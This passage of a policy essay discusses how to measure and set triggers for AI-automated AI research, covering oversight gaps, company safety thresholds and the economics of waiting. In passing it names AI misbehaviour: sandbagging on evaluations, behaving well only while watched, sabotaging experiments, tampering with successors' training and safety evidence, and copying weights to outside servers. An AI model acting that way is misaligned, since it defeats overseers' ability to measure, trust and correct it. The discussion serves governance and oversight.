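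Such tests can give early warning, since a company can learn that a model can do a job before letting it do the job. However, most of them cover software engineering. Real research has vaguer goals and takes longer, so rising scores can show that automation is getting closer without showing how close it is. Tests also become less useful once models reach the top scores. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, after which those tests couldn't distinguish it from a better model. Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* describes a post in which Pachocki said that a model may outperform people in some areas and still be difficult to evaluate in others.

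Companies usually want high scores because they help sell products. A trigger reverses this incentive, because a company that has to stop at a certain score benefits from testing its models half-heartedly. Weak testing also happens by accident. Anthropic (2026) admitted in its record of policy changes that some of its early tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. A misaligned model might also hold back deliberately, and Chan and colleagues note that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

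Test scores would also miss the crossing that Burtsev describes, since it can happen without any change in the model.

### How much of the research AI does

Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, which Anthropic has applied to itself, measures how much of the work AI actually does. Chan and colleagues propose several ways to check such ratings. Software could record how researchers spend their time, and a shift from writing code to reviewing AI-written code would be strong evidence of automation. A company could also report how much of its computing power it uses to run AI internally, or what share of its research budget it spends on computing.

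These figures change as automation happens, so they give less warning than tests. But they are better evidence of what AI is doing, because tests only suggest what it could do.

Any single measure can be misleading. Suppose a company spends $4 billion a year on computing for research and $1 billion on researchers, so computing is 80% of the budget. If the price of chips doubles, that share rises to 89%, even though AI is doing no more of the work. The number of researchers is a poor guide too. People may become more valuable as AI takes over the tasks around them, so a company might keep hiring until shortly before full automation, and a trigger based on layoffs could fire very late.

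A company can also easily make the share look smaller than it is by having an employee approve each result and then describing the project as led by people. Staff surveys can understate it even when everyone answers honestly, because researchers may stop mentioning a task once they no longer think of it as part of their job.

The percentage of research tasks automated is most misleading as a measure when automation is nearly complete. The last few human tasks can hold research back so severely that going from 90% to 99% automation could raise the limit on research capacity a hundredfold, while a government watching the percentage would see only a nine-point rise.

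### How fast AI is improving

Researchers can measure the rate of progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They can also measure how much compute it takes to reach a fixed score. If reaching it takes half as much compute this year as last year, efficiency has doubled.

The rate of progress is a lagging indicator. One unusually good model doesn't show that progress has sped up, so researchers have to wait for several more. If the rate has doubled, AI will keep improving at the faster rate while they wait. A company can delay detection further by holding back results, or make a doubling harder to reach by choosing an unusually fast period as the baseline.

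Faster progress can also have causes other than AI labour. METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and METR was confident that larger training runs didn't explain this. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy and works at OpenAI, replied in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that AI companies have also vastly increased the computing power they use to run models for coding, experiments and data. Some of the acceleration may therefore depend on how much hardware Anthropic can afford.

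A trigger based on the overall rate of progress can miss a large contribution from AI. Suppose AI improves by ten points a year, entirely through human effort. Research then gets harder, and the human contribution falls to five points while AI's contribution rises to five. Progress continues at ten points a year, so a trigger set at double that rate doesn't fire, even though AI now accounts for half the improvement. If the human contribution stays at five, the trigger fires only when AI contributes 15 points, or three-quarters of the total.

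Anthropic decided in July 2026 that this kind of case would not count, reasoning that progress may well continue at a steady rate if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere. That is a fair point about speed, but people could still be losing control of the research while its speed stays the same.

### How much people understand and decide

Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. This measure is the closest to the harm, because people who don't understand the research can't reliably correct it.

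A company can track human oversight by keeping a list of everything its AI systems may do without human approval. The list can give early warning, since the company has to grant a permission before a well-behaved system will use it. Staff could also answer a short survey after every major decision, such as starting a large training run. They would report whether AI proposed the options and whether they adopted its recommendation without much change. Chan and colleagues consider permission lists and decision surveys two of the easiest measures of oversight to start with.

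A harder test is to tell an AI agent to sabotage experiments inside a sealed copy of the company's systems and count how many attempts the usual checks catch. This shows whether anyone would notice sabotage, but not whether the agent would try it on its own.

Human control is easy to fake. A manager can approve a hundred training runs without understanding any of them, and staff may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. The number of problems people find can also be misleading. If reviewers find 40 faults in every thousand pieces of AI-written code in January and only 10 in June, the code may have improved, or the reviewers may no longer understand it.

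Planting known faults in the code can help show whether reported faults fell because there were fewer faults or because reviewers missed more of them. If reviewers find 40 real faults in January and catch 80% of the planted ones, the code probably has about 50 real faults. If they find ten in June and catch only 10% of the planted ones, it probably has about 100. The number of real faults would have doubled while the number reported fell by three-quarters. The method works only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones, which is difficult to ensure when nobody knows what the real ones look like.

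OpenAI has moved towards this kind of measure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI proposed shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, and rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review. OpenAI's later proposal would base the first capability threshold mainly on whether people can still monitor the models, because the company has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

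Because every measure fails in some cases, Chan and colleagues recommend using several together. They would be especially concerned if AI took a larger part in major decisions while the number of faults in its work rose.

A trigger's error rates depend on how it combines its measures. Suppose each of three measures misses a real danger 20% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time, and that their errors are independent. A trigger that fires when any one of them crosses its limit misses fewer than 1% of dangers but gives a false alarm 27% of the time. A trigger that fires only when all three cross their limits almost never gives a false alarm but misses nearly half the dangers. Combining real measures would work less well than this, because most of them rely on the same company's records and could all be wrong for the same reason.

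### What the existing thresholds measure

The main thresholds for automated AI research mostly measure what models can do and how fast AI is improving. The table paraphrases each definition and compares it with the start of full recursive self-improvement. These comparisons are judgements, because the definitions leave much unspecified.

| Threshold | What has to happen | When it would fire |
|---|---|---|
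| OpenAI, High | The model helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Before |
| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator | An AI agent is better at research than human scientists | At about the same time |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator | A generation's worth of progress takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months | Probably after, though people might still be doing some of the work |
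| Anthropic, replacement | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | At about the same time |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Progress doubles, or the company expects it to, plausibly because of AI | Probably before |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has already made progress substantially faster than in the past | Probably before |
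| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | At about the same time |
| EU Code of Practice | The model reaches a tier that its developer has defined | Depends on the developer |

OpenAI's two levels come from the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The company announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

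The framework treats the Critical level as the arrival of fully automated AI research. The lagging indicator for that level requires a jump like the one from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, in about four weeks. At that speed, three months would produce roughly three such jumps, or as much progress as 15 months did in 2024. By the time anyone could confirm that the acceleration had lasted, the company would be working with a model roughly three generations beyond the one that started it.

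The leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", should give more notice, but such an agent is already most of what full recursive self-improvement needs. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* concludes that both indicators trigger too late. A copy of the same essay, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, adds that OpenAI hasn't defined a generational improvement, explained how to compare releases, or specified how long "several months" is.

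The essay would instead require a halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, the point at which a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two months. The proposal has the advantage of a definite number, but to test it, METR would need a collection of two-month tasks and reliable estimates of how long people take to do them. Such tests are slow to build, and a model might pass the limit before they were ready.

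Anthropic's acceleration threshold is twice the normal rate of progress, while OpenAI's is five times. Anthropic compares the rate with both what it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest progress it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. Under the definition, AI is a plausible cause of the change only if automation, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of it. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

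In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold increase overall. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase. Making researchers twice as productive would not be enough, because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double the results.

The definition includes progress that the company *expects*, which makes it partly a leading indicator. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met the threshold on the basis of expected future models. But an expectation is harder for an outsider to check than a measurement, and a company under commercial pressure could lower its expectations to avoid meeting the threshold.

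Anthropic has changed this threshold several times. In 2025 it had a separate, earlier threshold for models that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached this level, and said that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. Later that month, it rewrote the policy and replaced the junior-researcher test with the present one, which focuses on replacing the whole research staff or doubling the pace of progress. In the current policy, Anthropic acknowledges that the acceleration threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

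Critics can reasonably complain that Anthropic replaced a threshold as its models approached it. In the company's defence, it published the changes, and it still declared the threshold met four months after narrowing the wording in July.

The same policy contains another threshold that depends less on research ability. It applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for deception, so that sabotage could plausibly cause a large and irreversible increase in the chance of a later catastrophe. For example, a model might be able to influence how its successors are trained and tamper with the evidence about their safety. This threshold would be met well before full recursive self-improvement, and of the company's definitions, it comes closest to describing the failures that make correction impossible.

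Google DeepMind's two levels, in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, resemble Anthropic's. The acceleration level is a lagging indicator because it requires AI to have sped up progress already, and the word "substantially" in its definition leaves room for argument. The automation level tests ability, so AI could reach it before Google hands over the work. But if Google handed over the work promptly, there would be little time between the two events.

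The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets developers that sign it define their own risk tiers and sets no common threshold for automated research. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what models can do, and at least one must be a tier that the developer's current model has not reached. Every signatory has to assess the risk of loss of control, and the code lists automated AI research among the capabilities to consider. A cautious company could set its tier at the automation of junior work, while a less cautious one might wait for full automation. It would then be up to the EU's AI Office to object.

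A threshold at full automation may still be useful for deciding who can use a model or how closely to guard its weights, but it gives too little warning to protect against an irreversible loss of control. The acceleration thresholds should give more warning, but none of these research thresholds directly measures whether people still understand the work.

### Weak and strong recursion

Ball thinks setting the threshold too early is also a danger. He distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself, from strong recursion, in which it can autonomously plan and develop its successor. These correspond roughly to recursive AI development and full recursive self-improvement.

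Weak recursion is very common. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, railways carried the materials for new railways, and programmers write software with other software. As far as Ball knows, strong recursion has never happened. People pass on knowledge that helps the next generation, but they don't design better brains for their children.

A threshold at weak recursion would therefore penalise a normal way of making progress. Ball expects AI-assisted research to improve medicine and materials, and notes that every leading company relies on AI for safety work, including monitoring other AI systems. He compares the fear of recursion to the shift in part of the climate movement from opposing carbon emissions to distrusting energy use in general.

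Ball works for a company that such a threshold would restrict, though he says he speaks only for himself. His argument is still strong against any rule that forbids using AI to help build AI. OpenAI and Anthropic would have crossed that threshold years ago, so it could not warn of anything new.

He accepts that even weak recursion could greatly speed up AI progress within about a year and make the best systems considerably more dangerous in fields such as cryptography and chemistry. To address these risks, he favours outside evaluators inside AI companies, audits and public incident reports. He would also support laws against handing control of AI development to AI, and wants people to stay in control "not just in name but in actual fact".

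That condition is hard to check, because weak recursion might turn into strong recursion without a visible step. Imagine a researcher who reviews experiments that an AI system proposes. In the first year she rejects one in five and can explain why. Two years later she rejects one in a hundred. The proposals may have improved, or she may no longer understand them well enough to object. The company's rules still require her to approve each experiment, and nobody can say exactly when the AI took over the decisions.

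There is some evidence that companies can miss such changes. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic has acknowledged it didn't always immediately notice a significant acceleration in its model development, and that it might fail to do so again. That admission is about speed, which is easier to measure than judgement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports OpenAI's warning that people could lose practical control as AI does more research that they struggle to monitor or direct.

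Ball could correctly answer that the two ends of a gradual change can still differ, as day and night do even though nobody can name the minute when dusk becomes night. Lawmakers deal with dusk by choosing a somewhat arbitrary time, before complete darkness, after which drivers must use their headlights.

A trigger for AI research could likewise lie between the two kinds of recursion. It might fire when an AI system can start a large training run without a named person's approval, or when reviewers catch too few of the faults deliberately planted in its work. Neither condition would stop a researcher from using AI to write code, and a company could meet either one well before AI was directing all the research.

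## Placing the threshold early enough

Once a developer or government has decided what to measure, it has to choose the value at which it will act. That value depends on how much the measured quantity will change while people respond. The mayor below the dam could work this out easily, because the water rose half a metre every hour. Many measures of AI progress grow by a roughly constant percentage instead, so each month of delay adds more than the month before.

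### Turning the response lag into a number

The critical level is the value of the measured quantity at which people can no longer correct the harm. If the quantity doubles every *D* months and a response takes *L* months, it will double *L*/*D* times during the response, which multiplies it by 2^(*L*/*D*). People therefore have to start responding at

trigger = critical level × 2^(−*L*/*D*).

Suppose a company counts the experiments its AI agents run each week without a person's approval, and its engineers believe that at 1,000 a week nobody could find and remove a fault in time. If the count doubles every four months and a response takes six months, the count will grow about 2.8-fold before the response is complete. The trigger therefore has to be set at about 35% of the critical level, or 350 experiments a week. If the doubling time falls to two months, the count will grow eightfold during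 the response, and the trigger has to drop to 12.5%, or 125 experiments a week.

This table gives the trigger as a percentage of the critical level:

| Response lag | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 84% | 71% |
| 3 months | 77% | 59% | 35% |
| 6 months | 59% | 35% | 12.5% |
| 12 months | 35% | 12.5% | 1.6% |

At 1.6% of the critical level, almost nothing will look wrong, and a government that orders a halt will have little to show the public except a forecast. Shortening the response time may be easier than defending such an early halt. With a four-month doubling time, cutting the response time from six months to three raises the trigger from 35% to 59% of the critical level and gives the company three more months of unrestricted development. Anyone who dislikes early thresholds therefore has a good reason to fund faster detection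 and decisions.

The trigger should be early enough to allow for slow responses, not just the average lag. If a response usually takes six months but one in five takes nine, a trigger at 35% will be too late in one case out of five. Covering the slow cases as well lowers it to 21%. A company that tests every three months should also add those three months to the lag, because it could cross the trigger the day after a test and not find out until the next one.

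Measurement error lowers the trigger further. If the true level can be up to 1.5 times the measured one, the company has to divide the trigger by 1.5, which lowers it from 35% to 24%. At a four-month doubling time, the company would reach the lower trigger a little over two months earlier.

The formula assumes smooth growth, but research ability jumps with each new model. Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months, each scoring 2.8 times as high as the last on some measure of research ability. A model at 34% of the critical level would not set off a trigger at 35%, and its successor would be at just over 95%. The company would then have almost none of the six months it needs. It can avoid this by applying the trigger to the next model's forecast score before training starts.

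Some quantities change by a steady amount instead of doubling. For example, the share of planted faults that reviewers catch might fall by three percentage points a month. If the company considers anything below 50% too low, and a response takes six months, it has to act at 68%, because the share will fall another 18 points before the response is complete.

### When growth speeds up

Companies estimate doubling times from past data, but recursive AI development might shorten them. In Eth and Davidson's model with *r* at 2, each doubling takes about 29% less time than the one before. Suppose the last three doublings took 8, 5.7 and 4 months. A company that averages them gets a doubling time of 5.9 months and sets its trigger at 49%. A more careful company uses only the latest doubling and sets its trigger at 35%.

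Both triggers are too late. The next doubling takes 2.8 months and the one after takes two, so the quantity doubles about 2.8 times during a six-month response. The trigger needed to be set at about 14% of the critical level. If the company waits for 35%, the quantity reaches the critical level in a little under four months, with more than two months of the response still to go.

Longer lags make this mistake much worse. With steady four-month doublings, a thousandfold increase takes about 40 months. If each doubling is 29% shorter than the last, it takes a little over nine months. A company that needs ten months to respond can't defend its trigger by arguing that the critical level is a long way off, unless it has good reason to think growth will soon slow.

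The obvious remedy is to set the trigger using the shortest doubling time that the evidence doesn't rule out for the months ahead. The drawback is that one fast quarter may be a fluke. Cunningham and colleagues' best estimate, which put the feedback loop below the self-sustaining level, would support assuming steady growth for now. But a company that assumes steady growth should recalculate the trigger after every new model, and should be quicker to lower it than to raise it. Lowering it unnecessarily would lose the company some months, but failing to lower it when growth speeds up may leave no time to correct the mistake.

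### When nobody knows the critical level

This arithmetic assumes a known critical level, but nobody knows what it is. One answer is to calculate the trigger for a range of estimates. If experts put the critical level anywhere from 500 to 2,000 unapproved experiments a week, then with a four-month doubling time and a six-month lag, the trigger could be anywhere from 177 to 707. This fourfold difference is only two doublings, so acting on the lowest estimate means acting eight months earlier than the highest one requires, and a government can debate whether that is too early.

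Another approach starts from the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which limit what a model may be able to do without further safeguards, from risk thresholds, which limit how likely a given harm may be. Other industries already use risk thresholds. American aviation regulators want the chance of a failure that stops an aircraft from flying and landing safely to stay below one in a billion per flight hour. For British nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

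Koessler and colleagues describe how to derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which traces how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm. Finally, it sets the capability threshold at the abilities for which the estimated risk would exceed the acceptable level.

Suppose a government will accept a one in 10,000 chance per year of a fault that nobody can correct. Its advisers estimate that a new model has a one in ten chance of having a serious fault, that tests miss such a fault one time in ten, and that a missed fault spreads beyond correction one time in a hundred. Multiplied together, these put the risk at the limit of one in 10,000. The advisers expect that if a model could run experiments by itself, the chance of a missed fault spreading beyond correction would rise to one in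 twenty. The overall risk would then be one in 2,000, five times the limit, so the capability threshold has to come before models can run experiments by themselves, unless better safeguards bring the risk back down.

This method's weakness is that its inputs are guesses. If each of the three inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27. The inputs may also be related, since a fault that tests miss is probably more likely to spread unnoticed. Koessler and colleagues consider current risk estimates highly unreliable, because AI has caused few incidents to learn from and nobody understands well how the systems work or why they fail. A company that has to stop at a certain risk also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to judge each step, so that no single assessor controls the total, and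 having regulators check the results.

Koessler and colleagues want companies to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds, and to use risk thresholds to inform those capability thresholds without setting them mechanically. Even a rough risk estimate is useful for this. They observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could possibly lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was. Neglecting likelihood can make a threshold too strict as well as too lax. For example, a model that could help design a weapon adds little danger if nobody who wants such a weapon can get access to the model.

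How much risk is acceptable is a political question, and other industries have not settled it either. One survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found that the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people varied from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The Dutch nuclear rule limits the yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people to one in 100,000, and of one that kills 1,000 people to one in a billion, so a hundredfold increase in deaths lowers the permitted chance 10,000-fold.

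Extending the Dutch rule to the whole human population would give a limit below one in 10²² per year. Nobody could ever show that an AI project met it. Supporters of a ban could accept that result, on the grounds that a project shouldn't go ahead unless it can be shown to be acceptably safe. But nobody wrote the rule with human extinction in mind, and applying it that way would also forbid any other activity that could conceivably cause extinction. Koessler and colleagues say that whoever sets a risk threshold should always take the benefits into account, but a limit that small would rule out a project however large its benefits were.

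Even without an estimate of the critical level, a company can limit how far its AI advances between checks. The ratio *L*/*D* is the number of doublings that would happen before a response was complete. A rule could, for instance, require the company to slow down whenever this ratio exceeds one. In the example with a six-month lag and a four-month doubling time, it is already 1.5. Such a rule would limit how much the AI can change while people are still dealing with a problem they found earlier, though it wouldn't show how close the danger is.

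### How large a safety margin should be

A wider safety margin means fewer missed dangers but more false alarms, so its size should depend on which mistake is worse. Koessler and colleagues think it prudent to use a wider margin for more serious and irreversible harms. A company following this principle could let agents come fairly close to the level at which they might corrupt a backed-up dataset, but keep them much further from the level at which they might copy their own weights to outside servers.

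The EU's code of practice already includes a requirement for a safety margin. In the safety chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers that sign the code commit to using criteria for acceptable risk to decide whether to proceed. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they have to quantify the margin, allowing for past gaps in their tests and for the chance that someone gets around their safeguards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that developers define the criteria beforehand, so that they can't relax them when a release is due.

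The full assessment takes place immediately before a model goes on the market, which is a problem for recursive AI development because the model may already have spent months working on its successor. Gilbert + Tobin note that the code also requires lighter tests throughout development, which helps. A developer that also wants its margin to cover internal use would have to calculate it before the model starts doing research.

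The formula needs a forecast of growth, which developers may soon have to write down anyway. METR's (2025) template for company safety policies, based mainly on the code, has a section for estimated timelines to higher risk tiers. If a company predicts it will reach the next tier in a year but reaches it in five months, outsiders can see that its other growth estimates are probably too low.

### What waiting is worth

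A company that stops at 35% of the critical level gives up real progress to avoid a harm that may never come. Economists have studied a similar choice since 1974, when Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness. Owners who wait a year can still build, but if they build now and then learn that the wilderness was worth more, they can't bring it back. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

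According to the irreversibility effect, keeping an option open has a value of its own when people expect to learn more. A cost-benefit analysis that treats the decision as now or never leaves this value out. The effect applies even to someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average outcome. The OECD calls this value quasi-option value, meaning the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

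An invented case shows how these fit together. A company is deciding whether to let AI agents run all the training of its next model. If this is safe, the company gains 10. If it isn't, the result is an irreversible loss of 100. The chance of danger is 5%, so the expected value of going ahead is

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

That is positive, and a company that considers nothing else will go ahead. But it could also wait, at a cost of 1, and use the time to run tests. If the project is dangerous, the tests reveal this with chance *d*, and the company abandons it. If they reveal nothing, it goes ahead. The expected value of waiting is

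0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × (1 − *d*) × 100 − 1 = 3.5 + 5*d*.

Waiting is worth more than 4.5, the value of going ahead now, only if *d*, the share of dangers that tests catch, is greater than 20%. With tests that catch 60% of dangers, waiting is worth 6.5. With no tests, it is worth 3.5, because the company loses 1 by waiting, learns nothing, and then faces the same gamble.

Longer delays need better tests to be worthwhile. If each month of waiting is a loss of 1, a three-month delay must have a more than 60% chance of revealing a danger, and a delay of five months or more is never worthwhile. False alarms also raise the chance of detection required. If the tests wrongly flag one safe project in ten as dangerous, a one-month delay is worthwhile only when *d* is above 39%.

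The result also depends on how likely the danger is. The next table keeps the other numbers the same and ignores false alarms. The company can also abandon the project, and doing so has a value of zero.

| Chance of danger | Value of going ahead at once | Better choice without tests | Waiting is best if *d* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | Go ahead | Never best |
| 2% | 7.8 | Go ahead | 50% |
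| 5% | 4.5 | Go ahead | 20% |
| 10% | −1 | Abandon | 20% |
| 20% | −12 | Abandon | 65% |

Waiting is most useful in the middle of the table. Even a perfect test isn't worth the delay when the danger is very unlikely. If the danger is likely, passing a weak test isn't enough reason to go ahead, because too many dangerous projects would pass it.

This reasoning can support either ordinary correction or a ban. Someone who puts the danger at 1% should go ahead. Someone who puts it at 20%, and thinks tests can't catch an AI that behaves well only while people are watching, should abandon the project, because *d* is then close to zero and more waiting would only postpone the same decision. This is the best argument that supporters of a permanent halt have against a temporary one. Its strength depends on how good the tests are, which researchers can estimate by planting faults and seeing whether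 the tests find them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to subjective probabilities applies to the 5% figure, and lowering that figure to 1% reverses the answer. But a government can't avoid the problem by refusing to name a number, because if it allows the project to go ahead, it is already treating the danger as small enough.

Their second objection is harder to answer. People often learn by using a technology, as the hospitals did with their sepsis tool, so waiting may reveal very little if it means doing nothing. The best way to learn might then be to take a small, reversible step, such as letting agents run the training of a small model on isolated machines. This still keeps the larger option open.

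### When keeping options open is the wrong rule

The irreversibility effect holds in some cases but is not a general law. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) asked how people's choices today should change if they expect to learn more before their next decision. He showed that when a choice is all-or-nothing and can't be reversed, the prospect of better information later always favours holding back now. He also found that a planner who can turn farmland into roads a little at a time, but can never reverse this, should pave less land at the start the more he expects to learn.

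But the effect can fail when someone is choosing how much to spend and how much to save. Epstein found that a person who expects to learn more about her future might reasonably spend more this year rather than less, even though she can't get the money back. A freelancer who will soon hear whether she has won a large contract can adjust in time if the news is bad, so she needs less in savings than one who won't hear for years. Epstein's result for a firm was equally mixed.

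Economists later narrowed the exception. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, in *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the effect holds more widely than most people had recognised. A closely related paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, finds that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later, but holds if keeping more flexibility makes information more valuable.

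Publishing a model's weights is close to Epstein's all-or-nothing case, so a developer that expects to learn something soon has a very strong reason to hold back. How much research to hand to AI agents is a choice of degree, more like saving. A company that expects much better fault detection next year might reasonably hand over somewhat more work today, provided it could still take the work back.

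Delay can also cause irreversible harm. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that irreversible harms call for extra precautions, and says that regulators who don't know how large or likely a harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. He also warns that precautions can themselves cause irreversible losses. If a precaution delays AI-assisted research that would have produced a medicine a year sooner, the deaths the medicine would have prevented in that year are permanent. The OECD notes that investments and the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, as when someone buys a fishing fleet that has no other use.

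Sunstein's comparison with an option is helpful because buying an option usually costs much less than giving up the project. A developer can continue its work while keeping the clean models, human-written code and researchers it would need to rebuild without AI. A regulator concerned about irreversible harm should probably ask for these before it asks for a halt, although they would not help with harms such as stolen weights.

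The most common objection to waiting is that a rival could get ahead. In the invented case, suppose that waiting also carries a 3% chance that a careless rival takes a permanent lead, with a loss of 50. That adds 1.5 to the expected loss from waiting, so the tests have to catch more than 50% of dangers, instead of 20%, to justify it.

Rivals also reduce the benefit of abandoning a dangerous project. If there is an even chance that another company will carry it out anyway, with the same result for everyone, abandoning it prevents only half of the expected harm. A company deciding alone would then need tests that catch more than 40% of dangers, even if it lost nothing by falling behind. A rule that applied to every company would return the figure to 20%. A trigger that is too early for one company acting alone may therefore be reasonable if it applies to all of them.

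Companies can easily abuse the argument that a rival will go ahead regardless. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. Every company's estimate of the risk could then be accurate, even though together they created that risk. A regulator should ask a company that makes this argument for evidence about the particular rival, including whether that rival would also wait under a common rule.

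### Using more than one trigger

Much of the conflict between acting too early and acting too late comes from using a single trigger for every response. Koessler and colleagues point out that many industries use two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics consider this rule vague, and some say it makes people harmfully cautious, but it lets a regulator require some risk reduction before the danger is great enough to justify a stop.

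A developer could use the same approach, with measures that take little money or effort at an early trigger and more demanding ones later. If the quantity it tracks doubles every four months and a full response takes six months, the developer might set the early trigger at 12.5% of the critical level and the later one at 35%. It could use the six months between them to test more often, rehearse a shutdown and agree who has the authority to order one. A false alarm at the early trigger would waste little money or effort.

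If this preparation cut the response from six months to three, the company could raise the later trigger to 59% and continue development for three more months before it had to stop. If a rehearsal showed that the response would still take six months, the company would have to stop at 35%.

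## Finding out whether the threshold has been reached

A trigger has no effect until someone notices that a developer has reached it. Outsiders can't easily tell, because AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own research. The best-documented attempt to check took place at Anthropic in 2026. The company had a threshold for a doubling in the pace of progress plausibly due to AI. It published its own estimates of that pace, and in August it let METR examine its internal data.

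### A right answer from weak evidence

In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models, up to and including Claude Opus 4.6, were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support it. The survey had too few respondents, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, which matters more in a small survey.

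METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field of research. If it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

The lack of public reports was informative only because customers had been using Opus 4.6 for three months. METR could not have learned anything from it about a model still inside the company, where recursive AI development starts. METR therefore asked for better surveys and indicators that give earlier warning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's case also relied heavily on private evidence, including its own research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

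### Measuring a change of pace

Anthropic tracks progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The statistics behind Epoch's index resemble those that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an ability *C*, and each test has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The model's expected score on the test is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A computer then looks for the values of ability, difficulty and steepness that best reproduce all the known scores. On a test with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with an ability of 150 should score 50%, and a model at 160 should score 88%. At 170 the expected score is 98%, so another ten points of ability would add less than two percentage points. Luck or a few badly written questions could easily hide that difference. If nobody adds harder tests, the index becomes unreliable for the most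 capable models, which is where researchers need it to detect an acceleration.

The choice of tests is also important. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on mathematics at the upper end. He would watch Anthropic's more closely, because coding agents matter more for starting a feedback loop.

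To find out whether the pace of progress has changed, researchers fit one straight line to the scores of models released before a chosen date and another to the scores of those released after it, then compare the slopes. The result can depend heavily on the date. Anthropic tried several dates when it released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, progress rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times the old rate. With the break a few months later, at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, more than four times the old rate. The second calculation had very few models after the break, so one exceptional model could largely determine the result. Mythos Preview was almost six points above the old trend, but Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only about one point above it.

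Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, describing the model's tests and risks. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the estimated acceleration was 1.5 times or more in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR estimated it at 1.9 in November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher than the Haiku card's because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

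### What METR found inside Anthropic

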